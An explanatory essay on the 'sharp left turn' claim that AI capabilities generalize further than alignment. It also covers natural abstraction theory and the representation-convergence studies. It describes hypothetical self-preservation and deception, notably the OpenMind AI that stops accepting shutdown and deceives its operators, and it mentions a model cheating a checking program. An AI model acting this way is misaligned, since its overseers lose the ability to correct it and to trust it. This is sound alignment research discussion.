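# Convergent concepts and the claim that AI capabilities generalize further than alignment

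## The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their builders intend. Much of the argument in the field depends on the prediction that once an AI system can act effectively in situations far from those in its training, its skills will carry over but its good behaviour will not. The usual slogan is "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gave the claim its best-known form in 2022. Soares also coined the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when he expects this to happen. The *Sharp Left Turn* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, defines it as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities spread across many domains during training while the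 alignment it showed earlier fails to follow.

The claim matters in practice because developers test and correct AI systems while the systems are still weak enough to correct, and count on the results holding for stronger successors. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, the good behaviour that developers see in those tests won't carry over to the stronger systems, even though the capabilities will.

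Four terms recur in the dispute. Capability is a system's ability to predict, reason, plan, and reach whatever outcome it aims at. A taxi driver who can find any address in town has a capability, whoever the passenger is. Alignment means that the system pursues what its makers intended. An aligned driver tries to reach the passenger's address by a sensible route rather than trying to run up the fare. Generalization means that behaviour learned in training carries over to situations unlike those in training, just as someone who learned to drive in a small hatchback can usually manage a van. A distribution shift is a change between the situations met in training and those met later, such as the first snow for a driver from a hot country.

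Now suppose the driver has a spotless record but has only ever carried locals, who know the streets and would complain about a detour. Then the driver moves to the airport rank, where the passengers are tourists. The driver's knowledge of the streets is just as useful there. A driver who cared about passengers all along might keep taking short routes, while one who only wanted to avoid complaints might stop. The record with locals is consistent with either motive. Soares and Yudkowsky hold that an advanced AI will by default be like the driver who was honest only because passengers would notice a detour.

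### Soares's argument and the OpenMind story

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) starts from a guess that a team will at some point build a system that generalizes far enough outside its training to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the world more or less single-handedly. He has in mind the sort of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. The system need not have practised its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without being bred over generations for rocket engineering. Soares also doesn't rely on recursive self-improvement, in which a system redesigns its own mind, since humans outstrip every other animal without being able to redesign their brains.

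At the same time, he argues, the system's alignment turns out to be shallow. His central analogy is human evolution, which selected strictly for reproductive success but produced people who invented contraception.

Soares illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory called OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds, and find it easy to get a system to pursue an objective they have described in English. They then train it to let certain "operator-designated" characters remove it from a game, so that they can shut it down later. They train it not to strip-mine in Minecraft, to keep its side effects small. They also train it on moral dilemmas, such as when, if ever, it may poison the operator's opponent, and it learns the right answers as easily as anything else. The staff conclude that alignment was easy and that MIRI had worried needlessly.

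After the system takes the turn, some of OpenMind's training still works. The staff had trained it out of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, and it avoids this mistake in every new field it enters. But the training to accept shutdown stops working, and the system starts wanting to stay in operation and to deceive its operators when that helps.

That pairing is the most useful detail in the story. The same people corrected both faults, with broadly the same sort of method, so the quality of the training can't explain why only one correction lasted. Wishful thinking costs a system something in every environment, whatever the system is after. Resisting shutdown costs it something only where a trainer has arranged a penalty. (It remains a story, and Soares chose its ending. It conveys what he expects and is no evidence that he is right.)

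Soares's explanation is that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". An attractor is a state that a system moves toward from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances, as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the lowest point. In his account, many different training situations teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so systems with very different histories develop the same capabilities. But the well has what he calls a free parameter, which is whatever the system is optimizing for, and he sees no comparably strong well that pulls this toward what the system's makers prefer.

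Soares then argues that the problem is worse than a missing force, because capable systems acquire instrumental goals, which they pursue as a means to other goals. The standard example is staying in operation, since a system can achieve very little once it is switched off. A trained reflex to accept shutdown therefore conflicts with what the system's own planning repeatedly concludes. Soares expects the planning to override the reflex, much as a child stops making habitual mistakes in addition after coming to understand arithmetic.

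Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, which Soares cites, illustrates what both think a developer would have to achieve. The task is to get an AI to place two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell requires great capability. Getting strawberries rather than something else shows that the developers can direct the AI. Its stopping afterwards suggests corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let its operators correct it, change it or shut it down. Soares thinks the asymmetry between skills and goals underlies the difficulty of both directing the AI and getting it to stop.

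Soares addresses the obvious objection that nothing could refute his prediction. He says in advance that he would not change his mind if language models answered moral questions as well as they answer other questions. Chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, he notes, but that gives no particular reason to expect a smarter chimp to drop its hunger drive once it understood genetic fitness. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might systems that pass certain capability thresholds without the turn he predicts, though he can't specify the thresholds beforehand. He concedes that, inconveniently, his view implies most of the early warning has already arrived, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. This makes the prediction as a whole very hard to test before the event. His reasons for it are easier to test.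 For example, researchers can check whether different learners really do converge by studying existing systems.

### Yudkowsky's version: reality "hits back"

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, states the argument more compactly. He writes that there is something like a single bucket of answers to questions such as what the environment is like and how to find out. When a system holds a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". In a neural network, the correction is made by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers a little after each error. Gradient descent also corrects a faulty way of forming beliefs, because that too produces bad predictions. These corrections are consistent with everything else the system has learned, since all of it concerns the same world.

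Yudkowsky argues that the choice of a utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how much an agent prefers them) is different because it has "unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning that there are many sets of goals an agent could examine, approve of and keep. A system with the wrong goals may do exactly what its trainers want in every case they test. Yudkowsky accepts that training puts pressure on goals within the range of test cases, but he denies that anything in the world corrects them outside that range.

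Two neighbouring items on the list help explain why he expects training to fail at alignment. He thinks complicated cognitive machines work because of a relatively simple core structure, which training can find because it is simple and suits any orderly environment, whereas alignment has no such core. He also thinks corrigibility is unnatural for any system that chooses actions by their consequences, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He says training a powerful system to accept shutdown would be like teaching a machine that has learned arithmetic that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might survive among familiar sums but would probably break among new ones. As evidence, he reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. One group's failure is some evidence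 that the problem is hard, but it doesn't show that no formula exists.

Both men say the claim applies only once capabilities have begun to generalize far, so a chatbot staying polite in an unfamiliar language or turning rude under a clever prompt doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

The claim still has defenders who work on current systems. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, says that a model that acts smart on its training data will usually keep acting fairly smart elsewhere, and that many people intuitively expect the same of acting aligned. The essay argues that they are mistaken, and that an AI may understand perfectly well what its supervisors want it to want and still want something else.

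### Two meanings of "generalizes further"

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase itself, which has two readings.

The claim can mean that the capabilities a system already has work in more environments than its alignment does. That seems doubtful. A thoroughly honest AI can be honest about chemistry, tax law or a subject nobody has invented yet, whereas skill at chess helps little with any of them.

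The phrase can instead be read as comparing what training produces. A system trained with human feedback on a wide range of tasks will probably develop general problem-solving ability, because few alternatives do as well across all the tasks. It will not necessarily develop general honesty, because being honest only where the raters can check would have earned the same scores. Soares and Yudkowsky need this reading, which lets them grant that real honesty, once present, would generalize to every situation.

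Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, reaches the opposite conclusion, partly because he uses the word "alignment" differently. He treats alignment as reward modelling or, more generally, the ability to judge outcomes. A reward model is trained to score outputs by predicted human approval, and developers use it to train another model. Millidge observes that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the main models, and infers that judging is easy and generalizes further than doing. But on the definitions given earlier, the ability to judge outcomes is itself a capability. A system might predict human approval very well and use the prediction to flatter people. So even if Millidge is right that judging generalizes further, Soares could still be right about goals.

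The dispute does not seem to be entirely about definitions, though. A developer with a good judge of outcomes can use it to train a system, and perhaps this gives the system the intended goal, but definitions can't settle whether it does.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the exchange, finds much the same gap. He summarizes the optimists as arguing that people generally find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he doesn't want one made. So if people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do, and its alignment would then extend well past its abilities. On his account, the optimists claim that if an AI is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, that motivation will guide it well in a great variety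 of situations. The pessimists doubt that training will give the AI such a motivation in the first place, which doesn't contradict the optimists' claim about what follows if it does.

Byrnes himself is mostly pessimistic. The AIs that worry him can generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them indefinitely, as human science does. Such a system would keep changing its own options and concepts, creating its own distribution shift. An obedient disposition would then have to persist in situations that neither the system nor its trainers had thought of when the disposition formed.

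### Taking the argument apart

Neither founding text argues the case at much length, and within months other researchers tried to. In 2022 Ramana Kumar published a list of nine arguments for the claim and seven against, remarking that Soares and Yudkowsky had not given particularly detailed ones. In reply to the "hits back" passage, he listed the argument that trainers also penalize bad behaviour, through data on human preferences, so the pressure towards alignment might be as strong as the pressure towards capability. Another argument against the claim is that alignment may need only a pointer, meaning whatever makes a system's goal refer to one particular concept in its model of the world, while capability needs a vast amount of knowledge.

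*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022), by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, including Kumar, restates the scenario as three claims: capabilities will generalize to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition, and humans won't manage to prevent or repair the failure. They marked two further ideas as optional: that all capabilities generalize at once, and that they do so suddenly. This was a useful clarification, because "sharp left turn" suggests a sudden change and the reasoning about attractors doesn't require one. Capabilities could spread over a decade and still leave goals unsettled, though people would have longer to notice. Krakovna and colleagues wrote much more about how capabilities might generalize than about why alignment would fail, and left the mechanisms for that failure to a later post.

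The reason for expecting the failure is the part in dispute here, and it comes apart into five claims:

1. Capable learners converge on shared concepts, because the world has a structure that any good predictor has to capture.
2. The world corrects errors of belief and skill, in training and afterwards.
3. Neither the convergence nor the correction settles what a system aims at.
4. Nothing else pulls a system's goals toward the target its makers intended.
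5. Capable systems acquire incentives that work against the restraints their makers trained in.

Someone could accept several of these claims and still reject the conclusion. If competence doesn't determine a system's goals, then competence alone won't align the system. Developers might still align it through deliberate training, unless nothing they can supply would keep its goals right. The claim about incentives matters because a system whose goals started out roughly right might keep them if no incentives pushed it toward worse ones.

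The claim about shared concepts comes from the theory of natural abstractions, which the researcher John Wentworth has done most to develop. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different learners would arrive at, because it keeps the information that helps predict other parts. The claim goes beyond what Soares and Yudkowsky wrote. Soares refers to common lessons about how to think, and Yudkowsky to a common bucket of answers. Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky flatly denies that an AI builds its thoughts from the concepts people use, and calls it alien "on a staggering scale". Explaining his conclusion through shared concepts therefore relies on a premise he rejects, at least for human concepts. The premise could also weaken the conclusion. If machines and people do come to share concepts, what humans value might be among them, and a developer would then have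 to direct the system at something it had already learned.

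## Why different learners arrive at the same concepts

The theory that different learners end up with the same concepts starts from the observation that most of the physical detail in any part of the world makes no difference a short distance away. A litre of air holds more than ten thousand billion billion molecules. They collide so often that a tiny change in the path of one soon scrambles the paths of the others, and the reading on a gauge on the far wall of the container doesn't reveal where any particular molecule was a second ago. The gauge responds to the pressure, so someone who wants to predict its reading needs that one number and would gain almost nothing by learning more about the molecules.

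Much the same is true of an oak, though less neatly. The movement of sap in one twig affects very little beyond that twig. Knowing that the tree is an oak helps to predict its acorns in October, the grain of its wood, and the look of other oaks in the next county. That summary is useful far away partly because there are so many oaks. If one tree were all that survived of the Earth, most of its DNA would be no help in predicting anything elsewhere.

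John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalizes from cases like these. The explainer *What is the "natural abstraction hypothesis"?* divides it into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away has a much lower dimension than the system itself, so a few quantities can carry it. The second is that a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same summaries, and that these are the high-level concepts people already have. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second, since a learner might do well enough without a short summary even if one exists. Wentworth discussed the hypothesis on the podcast AXRP (2022) as part of a plan for understanding agency in general, including in bacteria looking for sugar and in financial markets.

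The Telephone Theorem, one of Wentworth's early results, makes the point about distance more exact. In a long row of layers where each layer affects only the next, as in a game of telephone, no layer can hold more information about the start of the row than the layer before it. The amount of information therefore levels off eventually, and what remains passes from layer to layer almost without loss. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives a formal proof and is also the most detailed criticism of Wentworth's programme.

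### The two conditions on a natural latent

Wentworth's later work replaces distance with a simpler set-up, in which the world has two or more separate parts. A latent variable, or latent, is something a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, as a doctor uses an infection to explain a fever and a rash. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. The conditions use X₁ and X₂ for the parts and Λ for the latent.

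The condition they call mediation requires Λ to account for everything the parts have in common. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy requires that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In other words, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

An example in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* shows why a natural latent needs both mediation and redundancy. Alice draws a picture out of random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones. Bob adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are then a natural latent of the two pictures. If a latent left out one of the green lines, that line would still link the pictures, and mediation would fail. If it included one of Alice's purple lines, nobody could recover that line from Bob's picture, and redundancy would fail. A latent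 that meets both conditions contains all the information the pictures share and nothing else.

Real cases meet the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error ε in each, which they measure in bits. (One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.) The approximate form of mediation is

D_KL( P(Λ, X₁, X₂) ‖ P(Λ) · P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ) ) ≤ ε

The left-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the true distribution, written before the double bar, is from the distribution written after it, in which Λ does all the explaining. It is zero when the two coincide. The approximate form of redundancy is

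H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

where H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who has seen X₁.

Temperature is their standard example. Two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so a good measurement of either chunk reveals it. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide practically no information about those in the other.

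### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, with each equally likely. Anyone who knows the bias can treat the flips as independent, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. For someone who doesn't know it, the flips carry information about one another. The chance of heads is 50% on the first flip and 52% after one head, because a head is weak evidence that the bias is 0.6.

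The redundancy condition takes more care because a single flip reveals very little. With many small parts, the sensible version is that leaving out any one part makes no difference. (With only two parts, leaving one out means relying on the other, so the versions agree.) Someone who sees 99 of 100 flips and guesses 0.6 whenever heads are in the majority will be wrong about 2% of the time. With 999 of 1,000 flips, the same rule fails less than once in ten billion tries.

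Wentworth and Lorell point out that their error bound grows with the number of parts, and that grouping the parts usually improves it. They suggest treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two blocks of 500. If the 1,000 coin flips are split the same way, guessing the bias from either block alone gives the wrong answer about three times in a million. Seeing one block reduces the average uncertainty about which of the two coins was flipped from one bit to roughly a hundred-thousandth of a bit, so the bias is very nearly an exact natural latent between the blocks.

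### What Wentworth and Lorell proved

The theorem concerns two people, Alice and Bob, with different ontologies, meaning different sets of concepts for representing the world. Each has a model of the same X₁ and X₂, and both models assign the same probability to every possible observation. Each model also has latents that satisfy mediation, so each can explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Otherwise the latents can differ in any way. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the idea that two theories could make identical predictions and have nothing in common internally.

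Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then work out the value of Alice's.

In the exact case, we can prove that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Redundancy means that Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since both equal Alice's latent, her latent is then independent of itself, which is possible only if it doesn't vary. (Two dice that roll independently and always match must each be loaded to show a single number.) Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

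Conversely, if Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's whichever latent he uses, it must satisfy the redundancy condition. Bob can use X₁ itself, because X₁ trivially accounts for whatever X₁ and X₂ share, and he can use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, as the condition requires.

When the conditions hold only approximately, someone who knows Bob's latent is left with uncertainty about Alice's of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For the two blocks of coin flips, this bound is about 0.00003 bits. Any predictor that gets the flips right, and has internal variables that explain why one block resembles the other, must therefore encode the coin's bias.

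"Carry" is used in a weak sense here. The theorem guarantees only that someone could compute the bias from what Bob keeps, which may be a running count of heads or a list of the first 500 flips. Bob himself may never have thought about bias.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the bias could be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches nearly always give the same answer unless the coin is close to fair. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines Carol's answer to within about 0.12 bits.

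### From the theorem to the hypothesis

Some pairs of variables have no natural latent. Brothers' heights are correlated because brothers have the same parents and usually the same childhood. Knowing everything about the parents and the childhood would explain most of the correlation, but nobody could work all that out from one brother's height. Two good models of the family could therefore explain the same heights with different variables, and the theorem would not guarantee that one model's variables could be translated into the other's. Wentworth and Lorell say that an exact natural latent exists only where the parts obey a strict constraint, such as having the same temperature, and are otherwise independent. How much of the world resembles the gas rather than the brothers is an empirical question.

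Chan and colleagues complained that several of Wentworth's key claims lacked theoretical support, including the claim that the surviving information is low-dimensional, meaning that it fits in a short summary. The Telephone Theorem shows that some information survives perfectly, but not that this information is short. For example, the DNA that oaks have in common passes down the generations nearly intact, but it runs to hundreds of millions of letters. Wentworth largely agreed. He had expected the summaries to be short because they usually are in physics, and he conceded that this may not hold in general.

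The Telephone Theorem describes the limit of an infinitely long chain, whereas the 2025 theorem covers finite cases and quantifies the error. But the newer result shows only that translation between two models is possible, while the hypothesis is about what learners will use. Wentworth and Lorell offer an informal argument for that further claim. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a predictor with a bottleneck between its inputs and outputs should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that must cope with losing any one input should tend to track it. The argument is plausible, but a network with spare capacity could perform well without using natural latents.

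A natural latent also doesn't have to be a concept that anyone would recognize. The green lines in Alice's and Bob's pictures are arbitrary scribbles, but they meet the definition. Wentworth and Lorell treat natural latents as a foundation for more elaborate structures that look like everyday concepts, so the objection is fair but concerns a part of the project that they haven't finished.

Soares has doubts about the theory, which is awkward for anyone who uses it to explain his claim about capabilities. He reviewed Wentworth's research in 2023, though not thoroughly by his own account. He credited Wentworth with good intuitions but thought the technical ideas achieved less than they seemed to. Soares's argument about the attractor well doesn't depend on natural latents, so a failure of the mathematics would leave it largely unaffected, though it would weaken the attempt to explain the attractor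 precisely.

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* makes the more basic objection that abstractions depend on the observer. A system that listens to a wood at night detects different variables from one that photographs it at noon, and it has no reason to form concepts for things it can't detect. The theorem can't answer this objection, because it assumes that Alice and Bob predict the same observations. It allows them to disagree about everything else. If Alice is blind and Bob is deaf, they can still share the concept of a square table, which she knows by touch and he by sight, but the theorem doesn't imply that they will share a concept of red or of a minor chord.

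### Condensation, a second formal route

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a problem about storage. According to Abram Demski's review *Condensation*, Claude Shannon's information theory is about coding information when all of it has to be encoded. Eisenstat's theory is about information that people will consult a piece at a time, as questions come up. The essay *condensation and relevance* compares compression to mashing everything together, and condensation to sorting it into separate droplets, so that someone with a typical question has to look at only a few.

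Suppose people will ask questions about the 1,000 coin flips, sometimes about the first block of 500, sometimes about the second, and sometimes about both. A good filing system has three files. One holds the bias, which takes 1 bit, and the other two each hold the remaining detail of one block, which takes about 485.5 bits. Answering a question about one block requires reading about 486.5 bits, and answering a question about both requires about 972. These are the smallest amounts possible. Two files, one for each block, would store the bias twice, so a question about both blocks would require reading about 973 bits. The three-file system wastes nothing because the bias meets the two conditions on a natural latent. Given the bias, the blocks have nothing else in common to put in a shared file. Each block also reveals the bias, so keeping the bias in a separate file doesn't increase the number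 of bits needed to answer a question about one block.

According to *elementary condensation*, Eisenstat's result is that a body of data has a correct set of concepts, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it. Two different starting points lead to nearly the same conclusion, which is some reason to think neither result is an artefact of its definitions. But the ideal way to organize the data depends on which questions people are likely to ask, so the concepts seem to depend on the observer here too.

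### Tests on trained networks

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. The lists from two networks can't be compared directly, just as grid references from two different maps can't. Researchers therefore compare the patterns within each network, such as which inputs get similar lists.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people see are shadows of an ideal world. In one test they compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied more. In another they compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their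 captions. They found each image's nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted how many matched. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

Huh and colleagues' explanation resembles Wentworth's. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the range a network can learn. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that differences between sensors may prevent full convergence, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

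Several groups have since tested how much of this holds up under closer measurement. Some similarity scores rise just because a network is wider, meaning that it represents each input with a longer list of numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favors deep networks because they have more pairs to try. Large models tend to be better models, so both effects can look like convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) removed these effects by shuffling which caption went with which image and counting only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled pairs produced.

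Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. The correlation between the language model's capability and centered kernel alignment, a common measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and overlap among nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. They called this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, since Aristotle was Plato's student.

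The small size of the test collection is a further problem. Both Huh and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models on the same 1,024 images and captions. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a red hatchback may be a bus, because there is nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with larger collections. With 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model shared on average only 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, against about 0.1 by chance. With 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.08. This is still far above chance, which also falls as the collection grows, but it means there is almost no agreement about fine detail. For example, a vision model's nearest neighbour for a car might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make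 of car.

Networks of the same kind agreed much more. Two language models, or two vision models, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, so the measure alone doesn't explain the fall.

Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement between vision and language models held steady when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection, to cover the nearest 1% of items. At that coarse level, both kinds of model put cars with cars and birds with birds. Longer captions narrowed the remaining gap, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that uses the whole ordering of distances, the match between vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the best match between vision models. When Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, the newer ones no longer followed the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. The models kept getting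 better at tests of reasoning and knowledge, such as school science questions, without becoming any more like the vision models.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found support for part of the original claim. They argued that Gröger and colleagues had not separated the scale of a pattern (local or global) from its type (which items are linked, or how far apart they are). For each model, You and Jang's team joined all 1,024 items into one network with the smallest total link length, then counted the links that a vision model and a language model shared. This is a global measure that ignores distances. Agreement exceeded chance for all 204 pairs, and it generally grew with capability, as it did for nearest neighbours.

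When You and colleagues required the distances to match as well, agreement fell quickly. At a setting where a 10% mismatch reduces a link's weight by about 60%, the scores dropped to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for the global links. When the setting was ten times stricter, less than 6% remained in either case. They note that a stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores, and they put more weight on the finding that the improvement with capability also flattened out. Their main test used the original 1,024 images, so it doesn't address the objection about the size of the collection.

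*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers still don't agree on what the networks are converging toward. The natural abstraction hypothesis is one possible answer, and it fits the results somewhat better than the Platonic version does. An image and its caption share the information a person could work out from either one, which is roughly what kind of thing is pictured. The hypothesis suggests that networks will agree on that information and differ on details such as a car's pose or the caption's wording. It doesn't predict that distances between representations will match across networks, because a variable in one network can be a function of a variable in another even when the two arrange their numbers quite differently.

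But that looseness also makes the theory harder to refute. Critics have asked what would count as evidence against the hypothesis if examples of systems with different abstractions do not. A reasonable answer would be two good predictors of the same observations, one of which lacked a variable that met both conditions. The neighbour tests don't look for this directly. Stitching experiments come closer. They connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned conversion and check whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues cite several successes, including one in which a single linear map was enough to connect a vision model to a language model.

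### Shared world or shared data

A simpler explanation for the agreement that does exist may be that the networks learned from the same material. People produced the text and photographs, mostly about objects of a size and kind that people care about. Some people chose which scenes to photograph, and others described those scenes in existing words. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect the broad agreement they found because the internet data overlap.

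The networks also share training methods. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that deep networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn structurally simple representations. Two networks might then resemble each other because they were trained the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical point that similar representations do not establish that a single reality lies behind them.

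These explanations are compatible with Wentworth's, since people's photographs and sentences are about the world, and natural latents may well have shaped the words people use. But they differ on what a system would learn if it never saw human records. If learners form these concepts because of the structure of the world, a system that learned from raw instruments or its own experiments should also arrive at something like the concepts of trees and temperature. If today's networks have human concepts because they were trained on human data, that reason might not apply to later systems.

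Some researchers have begun looking for convergence beyond text and images. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, grow more alike as they improve and also come to resemble models of images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in world models, which are networks that predict how an action will change a situation. World models matter more for the dispute over capabilities and goals, because the systems that worry Soares and Yudkowsky would act on the world and learn from the results.

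## How contact with the world corrects beliefs and skills

Learners that share concepts can still get the facts wrong. Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions covers two different ways of correcting them. During training, an outside procedure changes the system after every error. After deployment, the system has to notice its own errors.

### During training

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction the training procedure computes a loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction was. Measured in bits, the usual choice is

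loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. If it gave it 1/64, the loss is 6 bits. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

Suppose a model has learned that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. Water boils at about 70 °C at the top of Everest, so the model will poorly predict the text of a climber's complaint about half-raw rice or a school exercise on air pressure. Neither text was written to teach a model about boiling points, but training on either pushes the weights in the same direction because both reflect the same physical fact.

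Lucius Bushnaq, who wrote the Goodfire essay on why alignment generalizes badly, adds that general skill lowers almost any loss, so training can go quite badly wrong and still make a model more capable. He imagines engineers who want a model to memorize weather records but load the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The model will recite the weather records poorly, but it will know more than before. Even a model that cheats a good checking program has to become cleverer to do so. Bushnaq suspects that most of the effect is on a much smaller scale, because every line of text contains details the designers never thought about, and a more capable model handles nearly all of them better.

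These are thought experiments, and he reports no measurements. The argument is also weaker for narrow training. A program that only plays chess gets better at chess, but there is no reason to expect it to learn any chemistry. General skill is an advantage when the training material is too varied for a collection of tricks to work as well.

### During use

Bushnaq's example of correction after training is a model with a false expectation about logarithms. In its training data, the answers to logarithm problems nearly always happened to start with a 2. The model learned to calculate logarithms properly, since it had to get the other digits right, but it also learned to expect a 2 as the first digit.

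Suppose an engineer asks the model to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, and the calculation needs the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.70. The model's habit of writing a 2 gives 2.70, which is the logarithm of about 500, so a quantity calculated from it will be too small by a factor of ten. The simulated bridge behaves absurdly. The model checks its steps, reaches the logarithm and recalculates it without following the habit, and the simulation then works. A better model might notice that its figures disagree with each other before writing any of the program.

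This correction doesn't need a trainer. The model only has to pursue a result that the false habit spoils and be able to see that the result is bad. Even a saboteur who wanted the bridge to collapse would need the right logarithm. Bushnaq adds that the flaw must be small enough for the model to still think clearly about what is going wrong. A model whose arithmetic was wrong throughout would have nothing reliable to check its answer against.

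The repair may not last, though. *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, reports that a deployed model's weights are normally fixed and that what the model picks up in one conversation disappears before the next. So the model that fixed the bridge today will start tomorrow with the same false habit and have to catch it again.

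### How much a capable agent has to know

If errors spoil results, a system that gets good results on many different tasks must have got a lot right about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *General agents contain world models*.

Their world has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and a fixed probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the lobby and then calling the lift, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues measure competence by a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance possible.

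Their theorem is that someone who can watch what such an agent does, given various goals, can work out the probabilities that govern its world. If p is the true probability that some action has some result, and p̂ is the estimate taken from the agent's behaviour, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on some pushes and not on others. Someone tells it to do one of two things: press a red button and then have the door open on at most 30 of its next 100 pushes, or press a green button and then have it open on more than 30. If the robot presses green, it is acting as though the door opens more than 30% of the time. The person then repeats the request with higher numbers until the robot switches to red. If it switches at 35, its behaviour implies that the door opens about 35% of the time,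 even if nobody trained it to estimate anything.

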